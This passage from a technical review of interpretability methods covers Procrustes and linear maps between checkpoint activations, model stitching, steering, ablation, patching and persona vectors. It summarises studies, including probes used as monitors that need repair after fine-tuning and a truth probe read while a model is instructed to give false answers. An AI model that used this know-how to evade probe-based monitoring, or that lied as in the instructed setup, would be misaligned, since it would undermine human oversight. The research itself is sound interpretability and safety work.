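Suppose the first coordinate of the early checkpoint's activations is 2 if the user has endorsed a claim and −2 if not, and the second is 1 for science questions and −1 for history questions. By the late checkpoint, training has rotated the activations by 90 degrees.

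| Prompt | Early activation | Late activation |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed, science | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Endorsed, history | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
| Not endorsed, science | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) |
| Not endorsed, history | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |

The early probe w = (1, 0) reports an endorsement whenever the first coordinate is positive. On the late activations it picks out the history questions instead and is right on only two of the four prompts. Multiplying the matrices gives

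XᵀY = [0, −4; 16, 0],

with semicolons separating rows. Its singular values are 16 and 4, and UVᵀ gives Q = [0, −1; 1, 0]. Applying w to a rotated activation is the same as applying Qw to the original one, and Qw = (0, 1). The probe now reads the second coordinate and is right on all four prompts.

### Linear maps and similarity scores

A rotation can't undo every change that leaves the information intact. Suppose the late network instead adds three times the topic coordinate to the endorsement coordinate, so that (2, −1) becomes (−1, −1). The early probe again gets two of the four prompts wrong. The best rotation moves the probe's reading for this prompt only from −1 to −0.34, which still has the wrong sign. A general linear map M, which can also stretch and shear, can subtract three times the topic coordinate and recover every activation exactly. Ordinary least squares gives M = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.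 An affine map also adds a constant vector, which corrects a shift in the mean.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a linear change to a layer's activations can leave the network's outputs the same if the next layer's weights apply the inverse. But they argue that a similarity measure should ignore only rotations and overall scale, not every linear map. Learning by gradient descent is faster along directions where activations vary more, so stretching a direction affects later training. A transformer's normalization steps also depend on an activation's length, which changes under stretching but not rotation.

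General linear maps also fit too easily. If activations have 512 coordinates and the late set contains 512 or fewer, all linearly independent, some linear map sends the late set exactly onto any early set. Kornblith and colleagues prove a corresponding result for similarity scores: if a score is unchanged by every invertible linear map, it gives the same value to every representation with at least as many coordinates as examples.

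Their own proposal, centered kernel alignment (CKA), ignores only rotations and overall scale. For centered activations, its linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The numerator equals σ₁² + σ₂² + …, the sum of the squared singular values in the Procrustes solution. CKA uses only these values, from Σ, and discards U and V, which the researcher needs to build Q. In the 90-degree example, CKA equals 1, which correctly indicates that the two arrangements match, but the researcher can't use it to repair the probe or to check which prompts a map gets wrong.

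### What the maps recover in trained networks

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested a rotation between two checkpoints of one Pythia-70m training run. McCann took a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 3 at step 3,000 and measured how much variance it explained in the activations from that step and from step 143,000. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, 0 is no better than always predicting the mean activation, and a negative score is worse than that. The autoencoder scored 0.907 at step 3,000 and −0.86 at step 143,000. After a Procrustes rotation, its score at step 143,000 rose to 0.73.

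Rotation, or the centering that precedes it, can therefore correct most of the failure, but the remaining error is still almost three times as large as on the original checkpoint. Rotation worked better between separately trained models. Among nine Pythia-70m runs with different random seeds, all at step 143,000, the end of training, it brought the scores to between 0.85 and 0.99. The early and late checkpoints of one run were probably harder to align because the model still had much to learn at step 3,000, after 2% of training. McCann describes the checkpoint result as a single data point, since it covers one pair of checkpoints, one layer and one seed.

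High explained variance can also overstate how well two sets of activations correspond. In a small transformer that McCann trained to check bracket sequences, an autoencoder scored 0.94 to 0.98 at most sites on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The score measures only how well the autoencoder rebuilds each rotated activation, not how closely that activation matches the early one for the same prompt. McCann tested the match between the Pythia seeds by correlating how strongly each feature fired on the same text. The average correlation was below 0.08 at every site before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. The rotation therefore recovered a real correspondence, but a much looser one than the reconstruction scores suggest.

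The size of the rotation can also overstate how much the activations changed. Between the two Pythia checkpoints, the distance ‖Q − I‖ from no rotation was 16.8, compared with about 32 for a random rotation. This corresponds to an average cosine of 0.72 between a coordinate axis and its rotated image. But in the bracket model, two checkpoints had a distance of 10.4 at the input, close to the 11.3 expected of a random rotation, even though the autoencoder explained at least 90% of the variance there without correction. The input combines nine token vectors with six position signals, so it spans at most 15 of the 64 dimensions. The fit can rotate the unused dimensions in any way without affecting the error, which probably accounts for most of the distance.

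A second study, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), suggests that rotation is often only part of the change. Dingeto continued training three models, apparently small eight-layer transformers trained on templated stories. Probes fitted at the start of this further training fell to near chance within 1,500 steps in all three models. Probes also failed in all six transfers between models trained from different seeds. An affine map fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations restored the probes' performance in all nine cases.

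Dingeto then tried more restricted maps on three of these pairs. Maps of rank 1 or 4, which can alter only a few directions, recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. Rotation recovered about half of it, and adding non-orthogonal changes of rank 16 to 64 restored nearly all of it. Only one of the three pairs came from two checkpoints of the same run, so "about half" is a rough guide to what happens during training. Still, the pattern fits the shear example, where the information survives but a rotation can't align it with the old probe.

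The same approach works on larger models after fine-tuning. Duan's study of outdated monitors tested a targeted set of 216 cases, and realigning the activations without labels repaired all 111 frozen probes that needed repair. But neither repair shows that the network still computes the information the same way.

Even a nearly perfect map between two models' activations doesn't establish that the same components do the same jobs in both. In McCann's bracket models, an autoencoder from one seed worked almost as well on another, after rotation, as on its own. McCann also searched for the best alignment of the two models' weights, then used the first model to predict how disabling each of ten components would affect the second. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69. The two models may have divided the work differently among their components, or the search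 may have missed the best alignment.

### Running one network's activations through another

Model stitching tests whether the later layers of one network can use what the early layers of another produce. In the version that Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) describe in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, the procedure is as follows:

1. Freeze both networks and choose a layer at which to cut them.
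2. Send each input through the bottom part of network B, then through a small trainable layer s, and then through the top part of network A.
3. Train only s, usually to lower the loss on the task. In a transformer, s is a linear map applied separately at each token position.
4. On held-out data, subtract A's own loss from the loss of the combined network. The difference is the stitching penalty.

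A small penalty means that A's top layers can work with B's activations after a simple transformation. As a control, Bansal and colleagues stitched in the bottom layers of an untrained network. The penalty was high, especially at deeper cuts, which indicates that the trainable layer could not learn the task by itself.

They then tested pairs of image classifiers trained on the same task from different random starting points. Every pair could be stitched at every layer, which raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points. Networks trained with labels could also be stitched to networks trained without them, which raised the error by up to about 5 points. In one of those comparisons, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the increase in error never exceeded 3 points. One reason for the disagreement is that CKA depends on every direction in which the activations vary,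 including those the rest of the network ignores. For example, adding a thousand coordinates of random noise to the activations would lower CKA, but the stitch could discard them.

Bansal and colleagues also stitched checkpoints of a single run. They took an image classifier's checkpoints from epochs 40, 80 and 160 and attached the bottom layers of each to the top layers of the epoch-80 checkpoint. The bottom layers from epoch 160 improved the combined network's performance, so the older top layers could use what the bottom layers had learned since, though the two checkpoints could easily have been incompatible.

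These experiments all used image models, and Bansal and colleagues suggested language models as a next step. McCann mentions a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that fitted affine maps between language models of different sizes and used them to transfer sparse autoencoders. Comparing two checkpoints of one run is a different task, because the architecture stays the same and the aim is to find what training has changed.

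### Stitches between networks that use different information

Two networks can be stitched together successfully even if they rely on different information. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) describes two networks trained on images of handwritten digits with colored backgrounds, one to classify by color and the other by the digit's shape. The stitch between them was then trained on images where each digit always had the same color. The combined network, which used the color network's early layers and the shape network's later layers, was more accurate than the shape network alone.

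Some shape information might have leaked through the color network. To remove it entirely, Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain patches of color and stitched it into one trained only on grayscale digits. The combination reached 100% accuracy on the color patches. They then replaced the bottom network with ten clusters of random vectors, one per class, and still got a full match. The stitch only had to map each cluster to a place that the top network already associated with one of ten answers.

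Bansal and colleagues' control did not reveal this, because an untrained network doesn't produce such neatly separated clusters. A penalty near zero shows only that a simple layer can translate between the networks on the chosen data, not what the networks detect in their inputs.

Part of the problem comes from training the stitch on task loss. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that such a stitch can send the top network activations far outside their normal range and still get the right answers. These stitches also failed basic checks, such as picking out the corresponding layers of two networks. The alternative is direct matching, which trains the stitch to reproduce the top network's own activations at the cut:

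minimize ‖s(B's activation) − A's activation‖, averaged over inputs.

When s is linear or affine, stitching is essentially the map between activations described above, followed by a run through the rest of the network. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) formally links stitching to similarity scores by deriving a bound on the error after stitching from kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA.

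Direct matching isn't enough when the cues agree on all the available data. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) therefore also changed the data. For each training image, they started with random noise and adjusted it until the bottom network represented it almost exactly like the original. If the bottom network detects only color, the generated image needs the right color but no recognizable digit. They then trained the stitch to match the top network's own response to the generated images. A top network that relies on shape responds differently to the original and generated images, even though the bottom network represents them almost identically. A stitch trained this way therefore does poorly on normal test images, so the two networks no longer falsely appear to match.

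In their image experiments, this corrected the failures that Smith and colleagues had found. It also revealed differences between ordinary networks and ones trained to resist adversarial images. The two kinds of network had appeared similar in earlier stitching studies. The method would be harder to apply to a language model, because text is made of separate tokens and can't be adjusted by tiny amounts.

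### A map that fits two different computations

The same failure can hide a rebuild between checkpoints, even with a pure rotation and no task loss. Suppose the early network again copies the user's stated opinion, while the late one guesses that opinion from the user's background. Each user says that milk is either good or bad for the bones. Let a be 1 if the user says "good" and −1 if "bad", and let b be 1 or −1 according to what people with that background usually think. Let u, also 1 or −1, represent something unrelated that both networks record. The early activation is (2a, u) and the late one is (u, 2b).

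If every user in the fitting data holds the opinion typical of their background, a and b are always equal. Swapping the two coordinates then carries every late activation exactly onto the early one. The swap is orthogonal, so Procrustes finds it, and the error is zero on both the fitting data and any held-out prompts of the same kind. A dairy farmer who distrusts milk reveals the problem (with u = 1 in both rows):

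| User | Early activation | Late activation | Late activation after the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy farmer who says milk is good | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Dairy farmer who says milk is bad | (−2, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |

The late network produces the same activation for both farmers, so no map can distinguish them. For the second farmer, applying the early probe after the map gives the opposite of what the user said.

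A few such users in the test set would hardly show up in an average. Each contributes a squared error of 16, and the early activations have a total variance of 5. If a fraction q of users hold an untypical opinion, the map explains

1 − 16q/5

of the variance. At q = 0.02 this is still 0.94, which most researchers would accept as an excellent fit. At q = 0.5, where opinion and background are unrelated, it is −0.6. Adding a few of these users to the fitting data wouldn't help either, because Procrustes would choose the same swap as long as they made up less than half.

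### Checks on a fitted map

The example shows why the researcher should measure the error separately on prompts where the possible cues disagree. Ordinary held-out prompts are still needed to catch overfitting, but they can't separate cues that always occur together. As with the probes, writing the conflicting prompts requires a guess about the new computation.

To measure how much of a fit comes from the map's flexibility, the researcher can shuffle the pairs, so that each late activation is matched with the early activation for a different prompt, and refit the map. A linear map between unrelated activations explains a share of the variance in its fitting data roughly equal to the number of coordinates divided by the number of prompts. With 512 coordinates and 1,000 prompts, that is about half. On new prompts, the same map would predict less accurately than the mean activation.

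A stricter version shuffles the pairs only within each class, for example among prompts where the user endorsed the claim. If the map fits the true pairs no better than the shuffled ones, it has matched only the class averages. This test would detect the problem with the stitch from random clusters, since two vectors from the same cluster share only their center.

The shuffled pairs must be unrelated. In another part of the study, Dingeto tested a probe against mismatched activations by shifting the data by one row. The probe scored 0.163, above chance, because adjacent rows often came from the same document and contained the same facts. Shifting by half the dataset brought the score down to chance. For the same reason, all passages from one document should be on the same side of the split between fitting and held-out data.

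Another check is to compare a restricted map with a more flexible one. Suppose the late network in the milk example still holds a faint trace of the stated opinion, so its activation is (u, 2b, 0.2a). If the fitting data include enough users with untypical opinions, a linear map can multiply the third coordinate by ten and recover 2a exactly, even for the farmer who distrusts milk. A rotation can't enlarge the trace, so it leaves a large error. Rotation is therefore better at detecting a rebuild here, but it would also leave a large error if the network still copied opinions and only recorded them on a smaller scale.

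The late network in this example never uses the trace, so the linear map's success on that farmer shows only that the stated opinion can still be decoded.

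## Testing whether decodable information is used

A probe can read a user's opinion perfectly from activations that have no effect on the answer. To find out whether the network uses what the probe decodes, a researcher has to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, separates three claims of increasing strength. A property is weakly decodable if a probe can predict it on new inputs like those in its training set. It is strongly decodable if the same probe still gives the right value after the researcher changes the property in the input. It is steerable if shifting the activation along the probe's direction has the same effect as changing the input.

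### Adding, removing and patching

Adding a direction, the steering described earlier, moves an activation h along ŵ, the probe's direction scaled to length 1. If the answer changes as predicted, this change in the activation is sufficient to change the behavior. But the network may not rely on this direction for ordinary prompts, where the activation may never move that far. Persona vectors, steering directions for character traits, depend on this kind of test.

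To remove a direction, the researcher subtracts the component of the activation h along the unit vector ŵ, which gives h − (ŵ·h)ŵ. If the behavior disappears, the direction was necessary for it on those prompts. If it continues, the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

Activation patching copies activations from a donor run, which can use another prompt or another checkpoint, into the run being tested. If the answer changes to match the donor's, the patched activations are sufficient to carry the difference between the two runs. Copying activations from a run without the behavior into a run with it tests whether the behavior needed the original activations.

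Suppose two coordinates of an activation are both 1 when the user has endorsed a claim and both −1 otherwise. The probe reads only the first coordinate, h₁. The network answers "yes" if a score s, computed by its later layers, is positive. On a prompt where the user endorsed the claim, the interventions give these scores:

| Score the later layers compute | Add −3 to h₁ | Set h₁ to 0 | Patch both coordinates from a prompt without endorsement |
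|---|---|---|---|
| s = h₁ | −2, answer flips | 0, undecided | −1, answer flips |
| s = h₂ | 1, no change | 1, no change | −1, answer flips |
| s = h₁ + h₂ | −1, answer flips | 1, no change | −2, answer flips |

The probe is equally accurate in all three networks. In the third network, the probe's coordinate is sufficient to change the answer but not necessary for it, because h₂ serves as a backup. Patching the whole activation flips every answer, which shows that the layer carries the information but not that the probe's coordinate does.

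All three tests need random controls, since a large enough disturbance can change an answer for reasons unrelated to the property. When adding a direction, the control is a random vector of the same length at the same layer and position. When removing a direction, the control should subtract a random vector as long as the removed component. Removing a random direction would do almost nothing, because in 4,096 dimensions it accounts for only about 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length on average. For patching, the researcher can add a random vector as long as the difference between the donor's activation and the original, or patch from a different prompt that should produce the same answer as the original.

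Even a vector of the right length can be a poor control if it points in a direction where the network's activations hardly vary. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, therefore drew half of his control directions from the 20 dimensions in which activations varied most. The other half were differences between the average activations for randomly chosen groups of texts. He also included a positive control, the direction along which the model's own answers varied. If steering along that direction has little effect, a failure to steer along the probe's direction is weak evidence that the network does not use it.

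### Lagged coupling in Pythia

Xun's Pythia study ran the adding test on four families of answer-format tasks at six model sizes and eight checkpoints, giving 192 combinations. One family presented the contrast alone, another added distracting cues, a third set the contrast against an answer the model already favored, and the fourth mixed it with related but wrong patterns.

For each combination, Xun trained a probe and also measured how well the model's own answer score separated the two labels. This score is the logit of a designated answer minus the logit of its strongest competitor, where a logit is the raw score a network gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. Xun then added the unit-length probe direction and measured the average change e in the answer score. The result is expressed as

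z = (e − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the effects of random pushes of the same length at the same site.

The probes were near their maximum performance from step 1,000 onward, but the models' own answers improved much more slowly. The 12-billion-parameter model's answer score rose from an AUROC of 0.524 at step 1,000 to 0.909 at the end of training. Steering along the probe's direction had no detectable effect (|z| < 2) in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint. Xun calls this pattern lagged coupling, because probes can read the information well before it appears in the answers, and steering remains ineffective for even longer.

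If the null effects follow a bell curve, about two of 48 tests would exceed the threshold by chance, and five or more would do so about 7% of the time. The only positive result, from the 12B model at step 8,000, was gone by step 16,000, and Xun accepts that it may be noise. The four negative results are harder to dismiss as noise because they all occurred at step 1,000 or 2,000, and all six model sizes had negative z-values at both checkpoints. Early in training, the push seems to have slightly lowered the score of the answer it was meant to raise.

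Xun preregistered two hypotheses, about whether the onset of control shifts with model size and whether control develops consistently over training. Both tests were inconclusive. The estimated slope against model size was 0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.60 to 0.87). On development over time, results for three sizes supported one hypothesis and results for the other three were inconclusive, so there was no majority. Lagged coupling therefore describes the data but was not confirmed as a prediction. A replication on two sizes of OLMo 2 found the same pattern with smaller effects, but under the preregistered rules, a replication with fewer than three sizes could count as "weak" at most.

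### Surface cues and small pushes

A Pythia model has completed only 0.7% of its training by step 1,000, so a probe that is nearly perfect at that checkpoint may be relying on the prompts' wording. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), for example, a probe distinguished two kinds of task perfectly at all 32 layers of an image-and-text model because it could detect words from the prompt templates.

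The usual comparison with an untrained network would help here, but Xun's checkpoints start at step 1,000. If the probe reads a surface cue, the failure to steer shows only that the network doesn't use that cue to choose its answer, not that it acquired the relevant information early and learned to use it late.

Part of the result still holds. By the end of training, the 12B model's answer score separated the labels fairly well, so information about them reached the output. Yet the push had no detectable effect (z = −0.56), so the network must have used some route that this push didn't influence.

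Another objection is that a push of length 1 may be too small. Xun replies that in the cells without a detectable effect, the effect stayed flat at every strength tested, and random pushes of equal length did no better. This makes it less likely that the push was too weak, but it doesn't rule out an effect at strengths above the largest one tested.

The unit-strength results show why a positive control would help. The largest average effect anywhere was 0.016 logits, which changes the odds between two answers by less than 2%. Random pushes typically had an effect of about 0.03 logits in the two largest models. So no unit-length push moved those models' answers much, and comparing the probe's direction with random ones can't show whether any push at that site could.

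The relative size of a fixed push also changes between checkpoints. In the 12B model, the typical size of the activation's component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16, so a push of length 1 was about 26 times that component at first and less than half of it at the end. Xun divides the effect of the push by the size of this component and concludes that the output depends on the component less and less in relative terms. But when the component grows 57-fold, this ratio falls even if the push's effect stays the same.

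*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows why the baseline matters too. A probe decoded the truth perfectly, but steering along its direction had no apparent effect. One model gave a rival true answers at a rate of about 0.20 without steering and between 0.214 and 0.226 over an eightfold range of steering strengths. This flat response is informative because the rate could have risen or fallen. In another model, the rate was already zero without steering, so the test could detect only an increase.

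### Repairing wrong answers with a probe

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) designed a test in *Legible Failures* that handles both objections better. It uses the name-and-word task described earlier, with eight new pairs in each prompt. To test for surface cues, they kept the list fixed and changed only the name in the question. A probe that detected only which words were present, or which came last, would be right one time in eight. The actual probes' accuracy averaged 0.371 above that baseline, and they beat it in 15 of 16 models.

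They then used the probe to correct the model's errors. They added a vector only when the probe and the model chose different words. The vector was half as long as the activation and pointed from the model's word toward the probe's. This procedure doesn't require knowing the right answer, and it raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 0.168 on average. Random vectors of the same length corrected between 2% and 18% of the errors.

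As a positive control, Ravulapalli and colleagues pushed the model toward the correct word instead of the probe's choice. This repaired every error in some models but only 18% of errors in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. In that model, a failed repair using the probe's choice is poor evidence against the probe, because even pushing toward the correct word had little effect at the chosen layer.

Ravulapalli and Chadha repeated the procedure at different Pythia checkpoints, with six pairs per prompt. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the share of errors repaired with the probe's target rose from 0.019 early in training to 0.668 at the end. Across all answers, including those that were already correct, the intervention lowered accuracy from 0.255 to 0.238 at step 8,000 but raised it from 0.323 to 0.753 at the final checkpoint. These results could mean that the information was present early and became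 usable late.

Their comparison of targets makes this conclusion doubtful. The rates below differ slightly from the ones just given, but all three interventions in each row use the same errors and strength.

| Pythia size | Step | Errors | Repaired with correct target | Repaired with probe's target | Repaired with random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 9 (3%) | 3 (1%) | 5 (2%) |
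| 1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 239 (80%) | 56 (19%) | 12 (4%) |
| 1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 241 (89%) | 174 (64%) | 21 (8%) |
| 6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 29 (13%) | 18 (8%) | 5 (2%) |
| 6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 98 (46%) | 35 (16%) | 7 (3%) |
| 6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 159 (87%) | 100 (55%) | 15 (8%) |

Pushing the 1.4B model toward the correct word at step 8,000 repaired 239 of 298 errors (80%), which suggests that its later layers could already use the information. By the end of training, success with the correct target had risen only to 89%, while success with the probe's target had more than tripled.

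The counts also set a minimum for how often the probe was wrong. When the probe chooses the correct word, the two interventions add the same vector and have the same result. The 183 additional repairs at step 8,000 can therefore come only from errors where the probe chose the wrong word, so it was wrong on at least 61% of the errors at that step. At the end of training, the minimum is 25%. In a separate set of runs, the probe was right on 74 of 321 errors at step 8,000 and 225 of 272 at the end. The increase in the probe's accuracy could explain most of the late improvement in the 1.4B model. Ravulapalli and Chadha do not settle whether it does, because they saved only totals for each intervention and used different layers at different checkpoints.

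The 1.4B model's response to the correct target changed greatly between steps 1,000 and 8,000. But the vector toward the correct word also came from the probe's weights, so a probe that has learned little may give a poor direction even when the target is correct. The 6.9B model's response to the correct target kept growing after step 8,000, and a late gain in usability is still possible in that model.

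The 6.9B model is also one of the models Xun could not steer. The two studies also used different tasks, directions and layers, so the difference in push strength may not explain the different results. Still, pushing along probe-derived directions can clearly change this model's answers on some tasks, though this doesn't establish that the unmodified network uses those directions.

### A wrong answer from logits that contain the right one

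When a probe is right and the model is wrong, it is tempting to say that the network lost the information on its way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a simple counterexample. Let the correct class Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The final activation R equals Z, and the network gives the two classes the logits

S = (0, Z − 2).

If Z = 0, the logits are (0, −2), and if Z = 1, they are (0, −1). The first logit is larger in both cases, so the network always answers 0 and is wrong on half the inputs. A probe on R recovers Z every time, but so can someone who sees the logits, because the second logit differs between the two classes. Adding 1.5 to the second logit on every input would correct every error.

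In terms of conditional entropy, which measures the uncertainty about Z that remains after an observation,

H(Z|R) ≤ H(Z|S) ≤ H(Z|Ẑ),

where Ẑ is the network's answer. In the example, the three values are 0, 0 and 1 bit. All the information disappears when the network picks the largest logit, and none disappears before that. Comparing a probe with the model's answers measures the gap between the first and last quantities, so it can't locate the loss.

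A fairer comparison is between a decoder trained on the final activations and one trained on the logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this for the 1.4B model and found no advantage for the activations on 193 errors at the end of training. The difference in log loss was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162. But the test was weak, because it had only 20 training examples per word and used a new prompt template. On those errors, the activation decoder was right 14% of the time and the logit decoder 18%, close to the 17% expected from random choice among the six listed words. In another of their experiments, six models had to track a variable's value through Python programs, and the probe did not outperform the logits in any of them.

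### Decodable information and the model's own report

The name-and-word experiments test whether the network uses information supplied in the prompt. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) instead placed a signal directly in the activations. They gave the model a prompt with nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations of one sentence, and asked the model which sentence it was. They also used a probe to try to identify that sentence from the activation at the answer position.

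In OLMo 3 32B, after 8.4 billion training tokens, the probe was right on 98.3% of trials and the model on 11.1%, the rate expected from guessing. In the released base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. The probe could decode the information about equally well at both checkpoints, but only the later model answered more accurately than guessing.

Training may have connected the signal to the answer, or the early model may have been unable to answer this kind of question. The probe had 288 labeled trials to learn from, while the model received no examples. Rubin and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the features the probe reads.

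The probe's success did not depend entirely on the model's training. At step 0, a probe with the same settings was right on 37.2% of trials, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. In separate random networks, the signal was still detectable 256 tokens after the list of sentences. Even with untrained weights, attention can carry a trace of a large disturbance to later positions.

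The gap in accuracy between the probe and the model's reports also depends on the layer where the disturbance begins. The main comparison added a vector four times as long as a typical activation at layer 0. Rubin and colleagues chose that layer and strength because the released model answered most accurately there. When they added the vector at layer 6, the same model was right on only 37.7% of trials, while the probe was right on 83.1%. A researcher who tested only layer 6 could have wrongly concluded that the model was generally unable to report the signal, when the setup was limiting its accuracy.

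### The parts of a probe's direction that affect the answer

A probe's direction can affect the answer even if much of what the probe reads does not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated these parts with a sparse autoencoder. They studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was under instructions to give false answers. If fᵢ is the strength with which feature i fires and dᵢ is its direction, the probe's score is approximately

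w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ).

They ranked the features by their alignment with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, and separately by how sensitive the gap between the "True" and "False" logits was to each feature's strength. The top 16 features in each ranking had only 2 in common. They then removed different sets of features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ for each one.

| What they removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in probe's score |
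|---|---|---|
| 16 features selected for alignment and firing strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 features ranked highly on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction mattered, but the features most closely aligned with it accounted for only about a third of that effect. Removing the features ranked highly on both lists changed twice as many answers as removing the most aligned ones, while affecting the probe's score much less. It also removed less of the activation's length (5.7% compared with 13.9%), so a larger disturbance can't explain the stronger effect.

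The random features are a weaker control because most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given prompt, so removing 16 at random takes away almost nothing. The difference between the other sets was also smaller on held-out statements, where removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for an equal number of features that ranked highly only on the probe's list.

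On 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The features may have made the network more likely to answer "True" in general, rather than carrying its judgment of each statement. Replacing each feature's strength with its average would keep this general effect and test whether the variation between statements matters.

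The experiment covers one finished model, but the same problem could arise between checkpoints. A probe's accuracy could stay constant while the features it reads gain or lose influence on the answer.

### Patching activations between base and post-trained checkpoints

Laubrock patched activations between the base and supervised fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. Both versions of each model come from the same pretrained weights, so he could copy activations without fitting a map between the two versions' activation spaces.

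One task was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in both base models. The models' answers were much worse at this, with a d′ of 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. The negative value means that Apertus gave "True" more support for false statements than for true ones. After fine-tuning, d′ rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to the measurable maximum of 4.54 for Apertus.

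At layer 16 of 32, patching the fine-tuned activations from the positions after the statement into the base models fully repaired their answers. The reverse patch, from base to fine-tuned, removed most of the improvement in OLMo 2 and all of it in Apertus. Patching the statement's own positions at this layer had little or no effect in most cases.

The two models differed at earlier layers. In OLMo 2, patching only the statement's positions transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12 but none from layer 20 onward. In Apertus, patching those positions never transferred more than 23%, while patching the positions after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10. Fine-tuning had improved the same behavior in both models, but in OLMo 2 much of the change was in how the network represented the statement. The base model's unchanged later layers could use that new representation. The probes at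 the answer position scored perfectly before and after fine-tuning, so they did not reveal this difference.

A patch transfers everything the chosen positions have accumulated from the layers below, so it shows where two checkpoints differ at that layer but not which computation produced the difference. Networks that combine layers from two checkpoints can also behave unlike either one. When Laubrock asked models whether textbook summaries came from a human or an AI, the Apertus base model had a d′ of 0.43 and the fine-tuned model had a d′ of −0.04. A network with its first eight layers from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the base model had a d′ of −0.50.

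Steering gave more ambiguous results. Steering along the truth direction changed the fine-tuned models' answers more than steering along the control directions did, but it had no clear effect in the base models. In the base models, even the positive control had no larger effect than random directions matched for the activations' normal spread, although it had a larger effect than those matched for length. The test may therefore have been too insensitive to show whether the base models used the truth direction.

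Laubrock also trained a model to use information that was already decodable. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 judgments of whether a news text came from a human or an AI. Sensitivity (d′) on a separate set of newspaper texts was 2.18 after training with correct labels and −0.06 after training with random labels. Probes on the texts' token positions transferred between the base and fine-tuned models with almost no loss.

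On chat messages, however, the same training lowered the answers to below chance, with a d′ of −0.58. Laubrock applied the base model's news-authorship probe to those chats and found that it also ordered them the wrong way. The probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of models trained on correct labels, and 0.04 with those of models trained on random labels. The models trained on correct labels seem to have learned to use a signal that the base model already represented, even where that signal was misleading.

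Patching could also reveal a change from the copying network to the person-guessing one. Adding or removing the "agree" direction can't distinguish the two, because both networks write to it, so patching earlier positions is more useful. Suppose a dairy farmer says that milk is bad for the bones. The researcher runs an otherwise identical prompt in which the farmer calls milk good, records the activations at the words stating that opinion, and patches them into the original run. This should change the copying network's answer but not the person-guessing network's. Patching the words that describe the user's background should do the reverse. The patch has to be made at a layer before later positions have collected the information. In OLMo 2, patching the statement had no effect from layer 20 onward, even though the answer still depended on what the statement said.

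## Steering directions carried from early to late checkpoints

A researcher can extract a steering direction for a trait at one checkpoint and add it to the activations of a later one. If the later model then shows the trait more strongly, its layers still respond to the old direction. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) ran this test on OLMo 3 7B with persona vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behavior.

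### Building a persona vector

A base model hasn't learned to follow instructions, so the team had it continue passages about a man called Alex. For the evil trait, one description presents Alex as intent on causing harm, and a contrasting one presents him as guided by a strong conscience. Each leads into a situation, such as Alex finding his neighbor's lost wallet. The procedure then has three steps:

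1. The model writes continuations for 20 situations, each combined with five pairs of contrasting descriptions.
2. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each continuation from 0 to 100 for the intended character and for coherence. Only continuations that score above 50 on both go into the vector.
3. At one layer, the researcher averages the activations over the generated tokens, separately for the two kinds of continuation. The persona vector is the difference, v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻.

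To steer a model, the researcher adds the vector at every token of the response:

h ← h + cμ v/‖v‖,

where μ is the average length of an activation at that layer in the model being steered. The strength c was 0.5 for three of the traits and 0.3 for humor.

The factor μ corrects for large differences in activation length between checkpoints. If the average length is 10 at one checkpoint and 40 at a later one, a push of length 5 at right angles to the activation turns it by 27 degrees at the first and only 7 at the second. The later model could then seem harder to steer just because its activations are longer. Scaling by μ with c = 0.5 gives pushes of 5 and 20, which both turn the activation by 27 degrees. The correction is imperfect because the extra length may come from a component that is the same on every prompt, in which case the push grows but the difference between evil and harmless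 text does not.

### The earliest usable vectors

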